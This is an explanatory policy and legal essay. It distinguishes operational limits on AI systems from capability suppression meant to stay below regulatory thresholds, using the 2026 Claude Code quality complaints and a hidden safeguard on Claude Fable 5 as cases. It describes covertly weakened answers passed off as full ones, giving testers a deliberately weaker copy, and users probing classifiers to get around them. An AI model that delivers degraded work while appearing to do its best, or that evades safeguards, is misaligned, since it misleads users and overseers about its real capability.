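# Operational limits on AI systems and deliberate suppression of capability: where the law could draw the line

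## Limits, thresholds and motives: what has to be told apart

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems routinely limit them. They cap how long a model may work on a task, block certain subjects, slow the service when demand is high and turn some customers away. Such a restriction is an operational limit if its aim is to run a service or prevent harm. Since 2023, governments have also begun to attach legal duties to AI systems above certain thresholds, which may give companies another reason to hold a system back. Capability suppression means making a system do less, or appear able to do less, to keep it below one of these thresholds, and from the outside it can look identical to an operational limit.

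Suppose a company sells a model that writes and repairs software, and that will work on a hard task for hours, trying one approach after another, if nothing stops it. The company caps its working time at 30 minutes per task, which halves the computing bill. The cap also lowers the model's score on a regulator's test of long tasks, moving it from slightly above to slightly below the threshold at which the company would have to pay for outside audits. The finance director wanted the smaller bill, the general counsel wanted to avoid the audits, and both signed the same memo. An engineer who later inspected the system would find the 30-minute limit in a settings file, but couldn't tell from it whether the company had wanted to save money, avoid the audits, or both.

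The company in this example is an operator, which here means whoever controls how an AI system runs or is offered, whether its developer or a business that deploys it. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly. Its operators include providers, deployers, importers and distributors, each with duties of its own (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*). The developer and the deployer may be different firms. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) separates the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it to users, and both from anyone who later retrains it or builds tools around it. A deployer could impose the 30-minute cap on a model that its developer sells without one.

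### Where a limit can sit

An operator can restrict a system at several points, from the start of training until an answer reaches a customer. In the table, model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and a safeguard is a filter, instruction or adjustment that stops a deployed model from giving certain kinds of help.

| Place | Example | Is the model itself less able? | What users get |
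|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer leaves papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data | Yes | Weak answers on the subject |
| Model weights | The developer retrains a finished model to overwrite what it learned about viruses | Partly, and often reversibly | Weak answers on the subject |
| Safeguards | A filter blocks questions about making explosives | No | Refusals |
| Resource caps | The model stops after 30 minutes | No, though long tasks fail | Unfinished work |
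| Contract terms | The terms of service forbid use for hacking | No | A ban if they break the terms |
| Version shown to testers | Testers receive a copy that gives up early | No | The full product |

Filtering the training data is the firmest way to limit a capability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that developers find it hard to remove a capability once a model has learned it, and that filtering avoids this problem because the model never learns it. Filtering may still fail to keep the knowledge out. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless material, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the request. Overwriting knowledge after training is weaker still, since a little further training on a small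 dataset may bring it back.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a safeguard that changes the model's weights. Yet according to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour "without altering underlying model capabilities", and a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo them. Refusal training therefore belongs with the filters, even though it is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge. It is better to classify limits by what the model can do once they are removed than by where they are located.

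Specialists do not use the word "capability" consistently. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, suggests that developers use safeguards and other controls to lower a model's capabilities before releasing it to the public. By the Forum's account, many of those controls would leave the model's capabilities unchanged and restrict only what people could get it to do. If a law drew a line based on capability, the choice of definition would decide cases, because a regulator who tests a model with its filters on may get a different result from one who tests it with them off. The proposal also shows that people concerned with safety sometimes recommend making a public system weaker. A rule that treated every reduction as suspect would catch developers who had followed that advice.

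Resource caps are harder to classify. Ansari describes how capability has been shifting from training to how a model is run. A system does better when it can sample many answers, reason for longer, or work in a loop with tools and memory. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 arithmetic operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference while it runs. If that is roughly right, the 30-minute cap reduces real performance without changing any weights. A regulator will find the model above the line when testing the weights with unlimited time, but below it when testing the product on sale. Both measurements are accurate, so the rule has to specify which one counts.

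Newer designs may make the table's distinctions even less clear. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* presents GRAM, a method for training one model with separate modules for sensitive subjects, so that a provider can choose which modules are active for each customer. A customer without the cybersecurity module gets a system that lacks much of the model's cybersecurity ability, which is stronger protection than a filter. But the provider still holds the whole model and can switch the module on for someone else.

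Contract terms don't change how an AI system works, but they can affect who finds out what it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, under threat of a ban or a lawsuit. The last row of the table, a weaker copy for testers, differs from the others because it costs the company no sales and changes only the test result. A working-time cap on the product, by contrast, gives customers less, and they may leave.

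### Lines that trigger duties and lines that forbid

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* defines a threshold as a decision rule in which someone compares a quantity with a set value, and those above the value face more scrutiny than those below. Crossing this kind of line, a trigger threshold, is lawful but brings extra duties. The report gives the example of American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which come under heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve. It also cites the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products, which is a ceiling because the law forbids manufacturers from exceeding it.

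Only a trigger threshold gives a company a reason to make a lawful product look weaker or smaller than it is. A bank can lawfully have $260 billion in assets, but it would have fewer duties if it appeared to have $240 billion. A toy maker whose paint is under the lead limit gains nothing by understating the lead further. If the paint is over the limit, the company has a reason to hide the lead, but it is then hiding a breach. An inspector who finds the lead can establish that breach without proving motive.

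AI law has so far relied mostly on triggers. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that a compute threshold should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and never as an end in itself. Developers' own safety policies mix triggers with ceilings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies, uses "capability thresholds" for the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protective measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that a developer may pause deployment or further development at these points until the measures are in place. The Forum describes a two-stage process in which a developer first tests whether the model crosses such a threshold and, if it does, applies safeguards and judges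 whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The first stage is a trigger, and the second is close to a ceiling. Safeguards should count only at the second stage, because leaving them on during the first could keep the model from crossing the threshold.

Legislators can draw a trigger threshold on several quantities, and the 30-minute cap affects them very differently.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common threshold measure in AI law so far. The cap doesn't change this number because it is imposed after training ends. A developer can still design a model to fall below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's objection that such a threshold rewards developers for designing models this way "without necessarily making those models less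 dangerous".

Lines based on intended use depend on what a product is for, whether or not its capability is capped. The EU AI Act treats education as a high-risk field, and Yew and colleagues point out that a company could carry fewer duties by presenting a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, without any engineering changes. Lines based on company size don't depend on the cap either. American workplace-safety rules, for instance, partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against general size tests for AI because small firms can build very influential models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

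Measured capability is the only kind of line in this group that the cap can move a product across. A test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities measures the danger more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does. Outsiders can also repeat the test, but they can check training compute only if they can monitor the hardware. However, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas it can measure capability only once there is a model to test. By then the developer has a finished product and many settings to adjust. Letting companies classify themselves would not solve this problem. *The California Report* describes an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms decide whether they were covered and met with "widespread null compliance".

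### Effect, knowledge, intent and purpose

The memo about the 30-minute cap helps distinguish four ideas that people often conflate. The effect of the cap is whatever results from it, such as a smaller bill, unfinished tasks or a score below the threshold. Knowledge is what the company was aware of when it set the cap. If its engineers had already run the regulator's test at several settings, the company knew what score to expect. Intent separates what the company meant to do from what happened by accident, so a programming error that stopped the model after 30 minutes would have the same effect without intent. Purpose is what the company wanted to achieve with the cap, which might be the saving, the score or both.

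People confuse knowledge and purpose more often than any other pair. An airline knows that its aircraft make noise, but it does not fly them to make noise. Similarly, a company may know that a cheaper service will score below a regulatory threshold, yet choose it for its price.

A law can be based on any of the four. Under a purpose test, a court looks at why somebody did something, while under an effects test it looks only at what the action does. The definitions of operational limit and capability suppression given above depend on purpose, which matches how most people distinguish saving money from evading a rule. But purpose is hard to prove, because the evidence is in the company's own memos and its staff's memories, and a well-advised company will soon learn to write memos that give financial reasons. An effects test doesn't require this evidence, but it would also cover many ordinary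 cost-saving measures, including the finance director's cap, even if nobody at the company had heard of the regulator's line.

A purpose test is even harder to apply when a company has mixed motives. One way to handle this is to ask whether the company would have set the same cap if there were no threshold. Suppose it set a 30-minute cap but would otherwise have chosen 45 minutes, which would have cut its bill by a third and left the score above the threshold. The company then set a cap to save money, but chose 30 minutes instead of 45 because of the threshold. A court that had to assign the cap a single purpose would be wrong whichever one it chose.

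### Between avoidance and evasion

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is lawfully arranging one's affairs to owe less, from evasion, which is illegal. "Avoision" blends the two words and refers to conduct near the border between them. Yew and colleagues apply the term to the EU AI Act, and include a type of behaviour in their study only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and is economically rational, meaning that it brings some tangible benefit over compliance, such as lower compliance costs. In one of their historical examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain plants with similar qualities that fell outside the rules.

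None of the criteria concerns the company's motive. The "intent" in the second is the legislature's, and the third depends on whether the conduct would be profitable, which an economist could determine without reading the company's internal memos. Avoision in this sense is therefore closer to an effects test than the word suggests, and a company could commit it unintentionally.

The 30-minute cap meets the first criterion if the rule measures the product as sold, and it easily meets the third, since it would be profitable even without the rule. The rest depends on what the capability threshold is for. If the legislature was worried about what members of the public could do with the model, a capped product may be less dangerous, and the company has done what the legislature wanted. If the worry was that thieves might steal the weights, or that the developer might run the model without limits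 on its own premises, the cap does not reduce the danger. A legislature can address such conduct directly with an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids arranging one's affairs to escape a rule that would otherwise apply, but a court would still need to know what the underlying rule was meant to prevent.

The strength of this temptation is uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Those figures favour a company that keeps to the letter of the law while looking for a cheaper category. But €400,000 is small for the largest developers. A vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and €400,000 is well under 1% of that. If such firms have a reason to stay below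 a threshold, it is more probably to avoid delay, outside scrutiny or restrictions on what they may sell.

Yew and colleagues caution that they found little documentation of avoision of the AI Act in practice, as they wrote when the Act was still new and firms were still working out their response. Much of their case therefore rests on analogy with other fields of law, where avoision does not always succeed. In American patent cases, for example, courts have rejected claims to an experimental-use exemption from several defendants who were pursuing revenue. No court had yet interpreted the AI Act, and Yew and colleagues accept that judges may close some of the routes they describe. They also allow that a loophole can sometimes produce innovation that benefits everyone.

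## Complaints that Claude Code had been weakened: caps, defaults and faults

In March and April 2026 many customers of the AI company Anthropic complained that Claude Code, its tool for writing and repairing software, had got worse. Some accused the company of secretly weakening it to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and later traced the decline to three changes it had made. The complaints were about cost and candour, and no regulatory threshold was at stake. But the dispute shows how hard it is for outsiders to explain a fall in performance, even when the operator has no rule to evade.

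### How an operator saves computing power

An operator that is short of computing power can ration access or use less of it on each answer. Rate limits cap how many requests a customer may send in a minute or an hour, and usage quotas cap the total over a longer period. Neither makes individual answers worse, though a customer may reach the limit halfway through a job. Anthropic tightened a quota openly on 26 March 2026, "to manage growing demand for Claude". According to VentureBeat, individual subscribers would use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, and an Anthropic employee expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before.

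Other savings can affect the answers themselves. Models like Claude write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and every word of it takes computation. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. More reasoning generally produces better output, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, but takes longer and uses more of the customer's quota. An operator can also save computation by shrinking the context, the text a model can take into account at one time, but the model can then no longer use whatever the operator removed.

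Lower numerical precision means calculating with fewer digits, which is faster and needs less memory. A modest reduction often makes little difference, though rounding errors can occasionally change which word the model picks. Routing sends requests that look easy to a smaller, cheaper model, so a hard question mistaken for an easy one gets a weak answer. Caching stores text the model has already processed so that the operator need not pay to process it again. It should not change answers, but it affects how quickly customers use up their quotas.

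### What users measured

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD, who filed it on the software site GitHub on 2 April. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the underlying analysis of 6,852 session logs. Claude read 6.6 files for every one it edited up to 12 February, but only 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

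The analysis also put the median length of Claude's reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February and 720 by the end of the month. Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning in March, so later figures rely on the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. Where both were visible, the two lengths were closely correlated (0.971).

These are substantial changes, but the logs came from one user, who had Claude write the analysis. The user's work also changed, from at most three sessions at once in February to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. The weekly figures fit the analysis less well than the averages do, because reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, within the period that the analysis treats as good.

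A more widely shared claim had weaker evidence behind it. BridgeMind, which tests how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, the model then behind Claude Code, had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. VentureBeat reported that the score on the six tasks common to both runs had slipped only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned another theory, that users had got used to the tool and begun to notice its flaws.

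### Anthropic's changing explanation

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to Laurenzo in early April and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and did not reduce the reasoning itself. He named two other changes that could have reduced it. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning. In early March, Anthropic had also lowered the default effort from high to medium, which Cherny called a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost for most users. A notice in the product had told users about the new default and let them opt out.

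A few hours later, after reading five transcripts from one user, Cherny reported a different problem. The user had set effort to high on every request, so the new default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while his team investigated. One commenter said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results.

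On 23 April, Anthropic published its full account, which identified three causes:

- **The default effort.** Anthropic lowered it on 4 March because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, with much less delay. It reversed the decision on 7 April and called it the wrong tradeoff.
- **A bug in clearing old reasoning.** From 26 March, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, which would make the session cheaper to resume. The bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude carried on working with little record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
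- **A word limit.** On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and promised to test more broadly, release changes more gradually and check the effect of each line in its standing instructions to the model. It also said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) explained that employees had missed the problems partly because they were using different builds.

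Anthropic's account does not explain the whole complaint. The decline shown in the logs began by mid-February, before any of the three changes, and the word limit came two weeks after Laurenzo complained. Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better, but Anthropic did not list it as a cause.

### The faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer. In its first notice, it reported that the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 had dropped for 56.5 hours after an update to the software that runs the model. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the wider decline to three overlapping bugs.

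One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

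The remaining bug was in the compiler, the software that translates the code for the chips. The model chooses each next word from the most probable candidates, which Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find. The compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely word. An earlier workaround for a mismatch in numerical precision had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

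In both years Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce what users were reporting. Its denials differed slightly. In 2025 it said that it never reduced model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In 2026 it said, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Users were judging the product, and the 2026 statement can be true of a model whose weights have not changed even if the company has knowingly set the product to think less.

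### What providers may change, and what the law requires

Providers' terms of service give them broad discretion to change their services. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to modify its services without notice, including by lowering capacity limits. OpenAI promised 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially affected customers, but did not promise the same for changes to the service. Google's general terms did promise reasonable notice of service changes that would materially harm a customer's use, except in urgent cases.

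European consumer law restricts such clauses. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a trader may change a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract sets out a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the trader informs them clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel, unless the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. Anthropic could argue that the effort setting let users do this. It could not argue the same about the bug, but the directive entitles consumers to have a faulty service fixed and, if that fails, to pay a lower price or end the contract. The requirement of a valid reason works as a purpose test, and the right to cancel as an effects test.

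None of this protects customers who are not consumers, and many people use Claude Code for work. American law has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements, so a company that cut quality while denying it could face a claim, as Apple did after slowing older iPhones. Contract law's duty of good faith may also limit how a company uses its discretion, although courts are reluctant to let it override clear terms.

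### Telling a saving from a fault

The table sorts the known changes by what Anthropic has said about them and lists the signs that users could have seen.

| Change | Kind | Signs visible to users |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, February 2026 | Product choice, possibly with a fault | Invented facts, even at high effort |
| Medium effort by default, March 2026 | Product choice that also saved computation | A notice, and a setting to reverse it |
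| Repeated deletion of reasoning, March 2026 | Fault in a cost-saving change | Forgetfulness after an idle hour |
| Word limit, April 2026 | Product choice that also saved computation | Shorter messages |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | Fault | Repeated trouble for some users only |
| Stray characters, August 2025 | Fault | Thai or Chinese text in English answers |
| Likeliest word dropped, August 2025 | Fault in a time-saving shortcut | Erratic answers |

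Only the stray characters pointed clearly to a fault, because adding Thai to an English answer saves a company no money. The other signs had more than one possible explanation. Some users noticed that their quotas were running out sooner. Anthropic had shortened the life of some cached text on 6 March, as one of its engineers confirmed, and it tightened the peak-hour allowance on 26 March. The deletion bug was introduced that same day, and Anthropic believes it also drained quotas by making the cache useless. Customers could not have told from a usage meter whether a deliberate change or a bug was responsible.

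It was reasonable to suspect that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Flat-rate subscriptions also gave it a reason to economise. By benvanik's estimate, one month's use under $400 of subscriptions would have cost about $42,000 at pay-as-you-go prices. That incentive does not show that Anthropic reduced reasoning when its servers were busy, and the evidence from the logs is mixed. Estimated reasoning was low at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, but it was also lower overall outside working hours than during them, and the highest hourly figure came from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

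The deletion bug shows that a decline in quality is not enough to establish a motive. Anthropic intended the change to save computation, but the damage was accidental and probably wasted some of the expected savings. The change to the default effort is harder to judge, because Anthropic knew from its tests that quality would fall slightly and cited both shorter waits and lower token use as reasons. It announced the change and let users undo it, which is evidence against a secret downgrade but does not show how much the company's own computing costs mattered.

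Outsiders could have narrowed the causes by running the same tasks at both effort settings, or through both a subscription and Anthropic's direct interface for programmers, which the company said was unaffected. Such tests would show which part of the product had changed, but not why. Users' logs would have looked the same if a legal threshold had been at stake, as with the 30-minute cap. Anthropic had better evidence in its own records, from which Cherny could see that a user had asked for high effort and that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns that went wrong. Test results from before a release would show what staff knew, and messages about the alternatives they rejected might show what they wanted.

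## Claude Fable 5 and the limits users could not see

On 9 June 2026, less than seven weeks after explaining the Claude Code faults, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with a deliberate limit that users could not see. It was a public version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to a few trusted partners. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Most of these notify users when they take effect, but the one that applied to requests for help with building advanced AI models did not. Anthropic apologised and replaced that safeguard within two days.

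### The original passage and its replacement

Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit in the model's system card, the capabilities and safety document it publishes with each major release. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that it had added "interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests aimed at developing frontier large language models, the most advanced models of Claude's type. Its examples were building the systems for pretraining (the first stage of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing specialised chips.

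It named several techniques. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before it reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers the operator adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually means training a small set of extra weights, which the operator can attach or leave off. The operator can remove any of these to restore the full model, so they count as safeguards, though Anthropic later called them "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

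Anthropic stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also quoted Anthropic's promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". Many people on social media insisted that the true rate must be much higher. No one outside the company could check, because affected users saw nothing unusual.

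Researchers and developers began to object within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic told developers it had hidden the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so a visible one has to be more robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false alarms. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, but Anthropic warned that the new safeguard would flag more harmless requests.

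Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. According to the changelog, it rewrote the description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the behaviour of models running the old version. The passage on safeguards no longer mentions a limit that users cannot see. Anthropic kept a short section on the old version because it had tested whether the limits distressed the model. Early prototypes of the limits had caused "repeated reasoning failures" and apparent distress, but Anthropic found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

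### The visible limits on cybersecurity and biology

Fable 5's other new limits rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check whether requests involve restricted subjects. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal that includes the general category of the reason, unless they have opted for automatic fallback to another model.

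| | Cybersecurity and biology | Model development, at launch | Model development, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal | Weakened answer from Fable 5 | Answer from Opus 4.8, or a refusal |
| Notice to the user | Every time | None | Every time |
| False alarms | Frequent | Very few, according to Anthropic | More than at launch |

Because the fallback is visible, testers can measure how it affects performance. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A tester who saw a similar gap on model-development tasks on launch day would have had no notices to count, and might have attributed the gap to the prompt or chance.

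Visible limits are also cruder. Mowshowitz estimated that something like 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards, and found the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad. He accepted Anthropic's point that every notice helps people who want to get around a limit. One user claimed that Fable 5 would help with his research as long as he never used the word "improve", although Mowshowitz took such reports to be mostly jokes or guesses. He still thought secrecy did more damage, arguing that having users worry about sabotage on 3% of queries is much worse than openly downgrading 0.3% of them.

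### Safety or competition

Anthropic said its motive was safety. Both versions of the card cite its Risk Report of February 2026, which raised the concern of "accelerating other AI developers" who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. The limit's narrow scope fits the explanation, since Anthropic aimed it at training frontier models and not at AI research in general. Mowshowitz reports that the company later named foreign adversaries as its main target. Terms of service and bans on individual accounts do little to stop them.

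Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence for a competitive motive. In both versions of the card, it says that its terms forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude, and it presents the safeguard as a way to enforce that ban. In a heading in the revised card, it calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". This suggests that at least some staff thought of the limits in commercial terms, though a heading is weak evidence of why a company made a decision. Goldman notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to protect its lead, but no evidence links the filing to this limit.

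Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He wrote that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. His objection is strong against any claim that the limit would slow AI development as a whole, but weaker against Anthropic's narrower concern about developers with poor safeguards. However, that concern depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that.

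Mowshowitz noticed another tension, since Anthropic concluded in the same card that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers and did not meet the company's threshold for the risks of automated research. Anthropic could reply that a model may help a rival considerably without reaching such a high threshold.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not built a classifier for the subject, as it had for biology, if the subject was a real safety priority. He saw the limit as a quiet tactic to entrench the company's market position. Anthropic later explained that a hidden safeguard was quicker to release, which answers his question but does not settle the company's motive. After the change, Lambert praised the company's speed but said that it had not fully repaired the broken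 trust.

One way to separate the motives is to ask how Anthropic would treat a careful competitor. A company worried only about safety could exempt developers whose safeguards it had checked, much as Anthropic was starting to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5, while a company worried only about competition would refuse them too. As the card describes it, Anthropic's ban on developing competing models applies however careful the developer is. But the ban is older than the safeguard, and Anthropic may have had more than one reason to enforce it. Mowshowitz thought a mixture of motives was plausible.

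On either reading, Anthropic did not suppress capability in the sense used here, because it was not trying to keep the model below a regulatory threshold. If its motive was safety, the hidden limit was an operational limit. If it only wanted to hinder competitors, the limit fitted neither category, and a rule that recognised only those two would not cover it.

### The restriction and the secrecy

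Mowshowitz considered the restriction itself legitimate, even if Anthropic's reasons were largely commercial. Customers who disliked Fable 5's limits could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. But he thought Anthropic "simply cannot" leave users to wonder whether it was quietly altering their requests.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken a model's work on AI research without telling the user. He also thought the episode would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. But according to Mowshowitz, Ball considered the visible limits crude but basically necessary for now, and credited Anthropic with reversing course quickly.

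*Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, objects to limiting competitors' use even when users can see the limits. It compares the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival applications on Windows. The visible fallback resolves Ball's objection but not this one, which is about market power and would mainly be a matter for competition law.

Mowshowitz also raised a problem with banning all hidden limits. Every AI company trains its models to avoid some kinds of output, such as sexual or violent material. Users are not told what this training has changed, and often the developer does not fully know either, so no developer could meet a duty to disclose every limit. A narrower duty could cover limits that an operator applies when it detects a particular kind of request. Anthropic's system had to detect such requests to weaken the answers, so it could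 also have notified the user.

### What developers' own rules say

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to behave. Under the constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task without explaining why, but it should be open about not helping. Anthropic treats it as a form of dishonesty for Claude to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. It also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even when a business has restricted the subject, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, models should by default not mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes.

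These rules cover the model's behaviour but include little about what a company may do to it. With a steering vector in place, Claude might have done its best and told no lies, while only Anthropic knew that the answer was weaker than it could have been. Anthropic could therefore argue that the hidden limit did not break the constitution. But the user still received a weakened answer that looked like a full one, just as if Claude had held back.

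When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 in testing which parts of the constitution it endorsed least, the model raised a related objection. It argued that publishing norms is not enough to make a practice honest, because most users have not read them, and wrote that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person". The same objection applies to a warning in a system card.

### Deception under American law

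Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Unlike the European rules on digital services, it can also protect business customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases on behalf of small firms. To establish deception, the FTC must show that a company's representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices about the product.

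None of these elements requires proof that the company meant to mislead anyone. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) describes it as well settled that motive is irrelevant to liability. So the FTC would not have to decide whether Anthropic acted out of concern about dangerous AI or about its competitors.

**Representation or omission.** Anthropic expressly claimed in its launch post, which Interconnects quotes, that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback and that in those sessions Fable 5's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". Sessions with the hidden limit involved no fallback, so the claim covered them. Anthropic could defend the claim as a statement about average performance, which a limit on 0.03% of traffic would barely change. But the claim was probably false for a customer whose request triggered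 the limit, unless Mythos 5 had the same limit.

The post also promised to inform users whenever Opus 4.8 took over. A reader could reasonably conclude that an answer without a notice came from Fable 5 at its full capability. That would be an implied claim. Sayyed explains that the FTC can rely on the wording alone only if the implication is reasonably clear. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of how consumers understood the words. If the FTC could not establish the implied claim, it could still argue that Anthropic had omitted something users needed to know.

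**Likely to mislead.** Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, points out that the FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived. The main dispute would be whether a paragraph in a 319-page document counts as disclosure. In favor of counting it, Anthropic volunteered the information, outsiders might never have discovered the limit otherwise, and critics found the passage on the day of release. But the law requires a qualification to be clear and conspicuous, and Sayyed confirms that fine print does not cure a prominent contrary impression. Most customers would have seen the launch post or the product, and few would have read the document.

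AI researchers are a harder case. When a practice is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, and researchers are the people most likely to read a system card. But someone who had read all 319 pages would have learned only that Anthropic was weakening some answers. They could not have told whether a particular answer had been weakened, which is more important when deciding whether to rely on it.

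**Materiality.** The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as well as claims about central characteristics such as performance. It considers other implied claims more carefully. The small share of affected traffic would be of limited help to Anthropic, because materiality depends on whether the information would matter to the customers concerned. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust it for his work building models.

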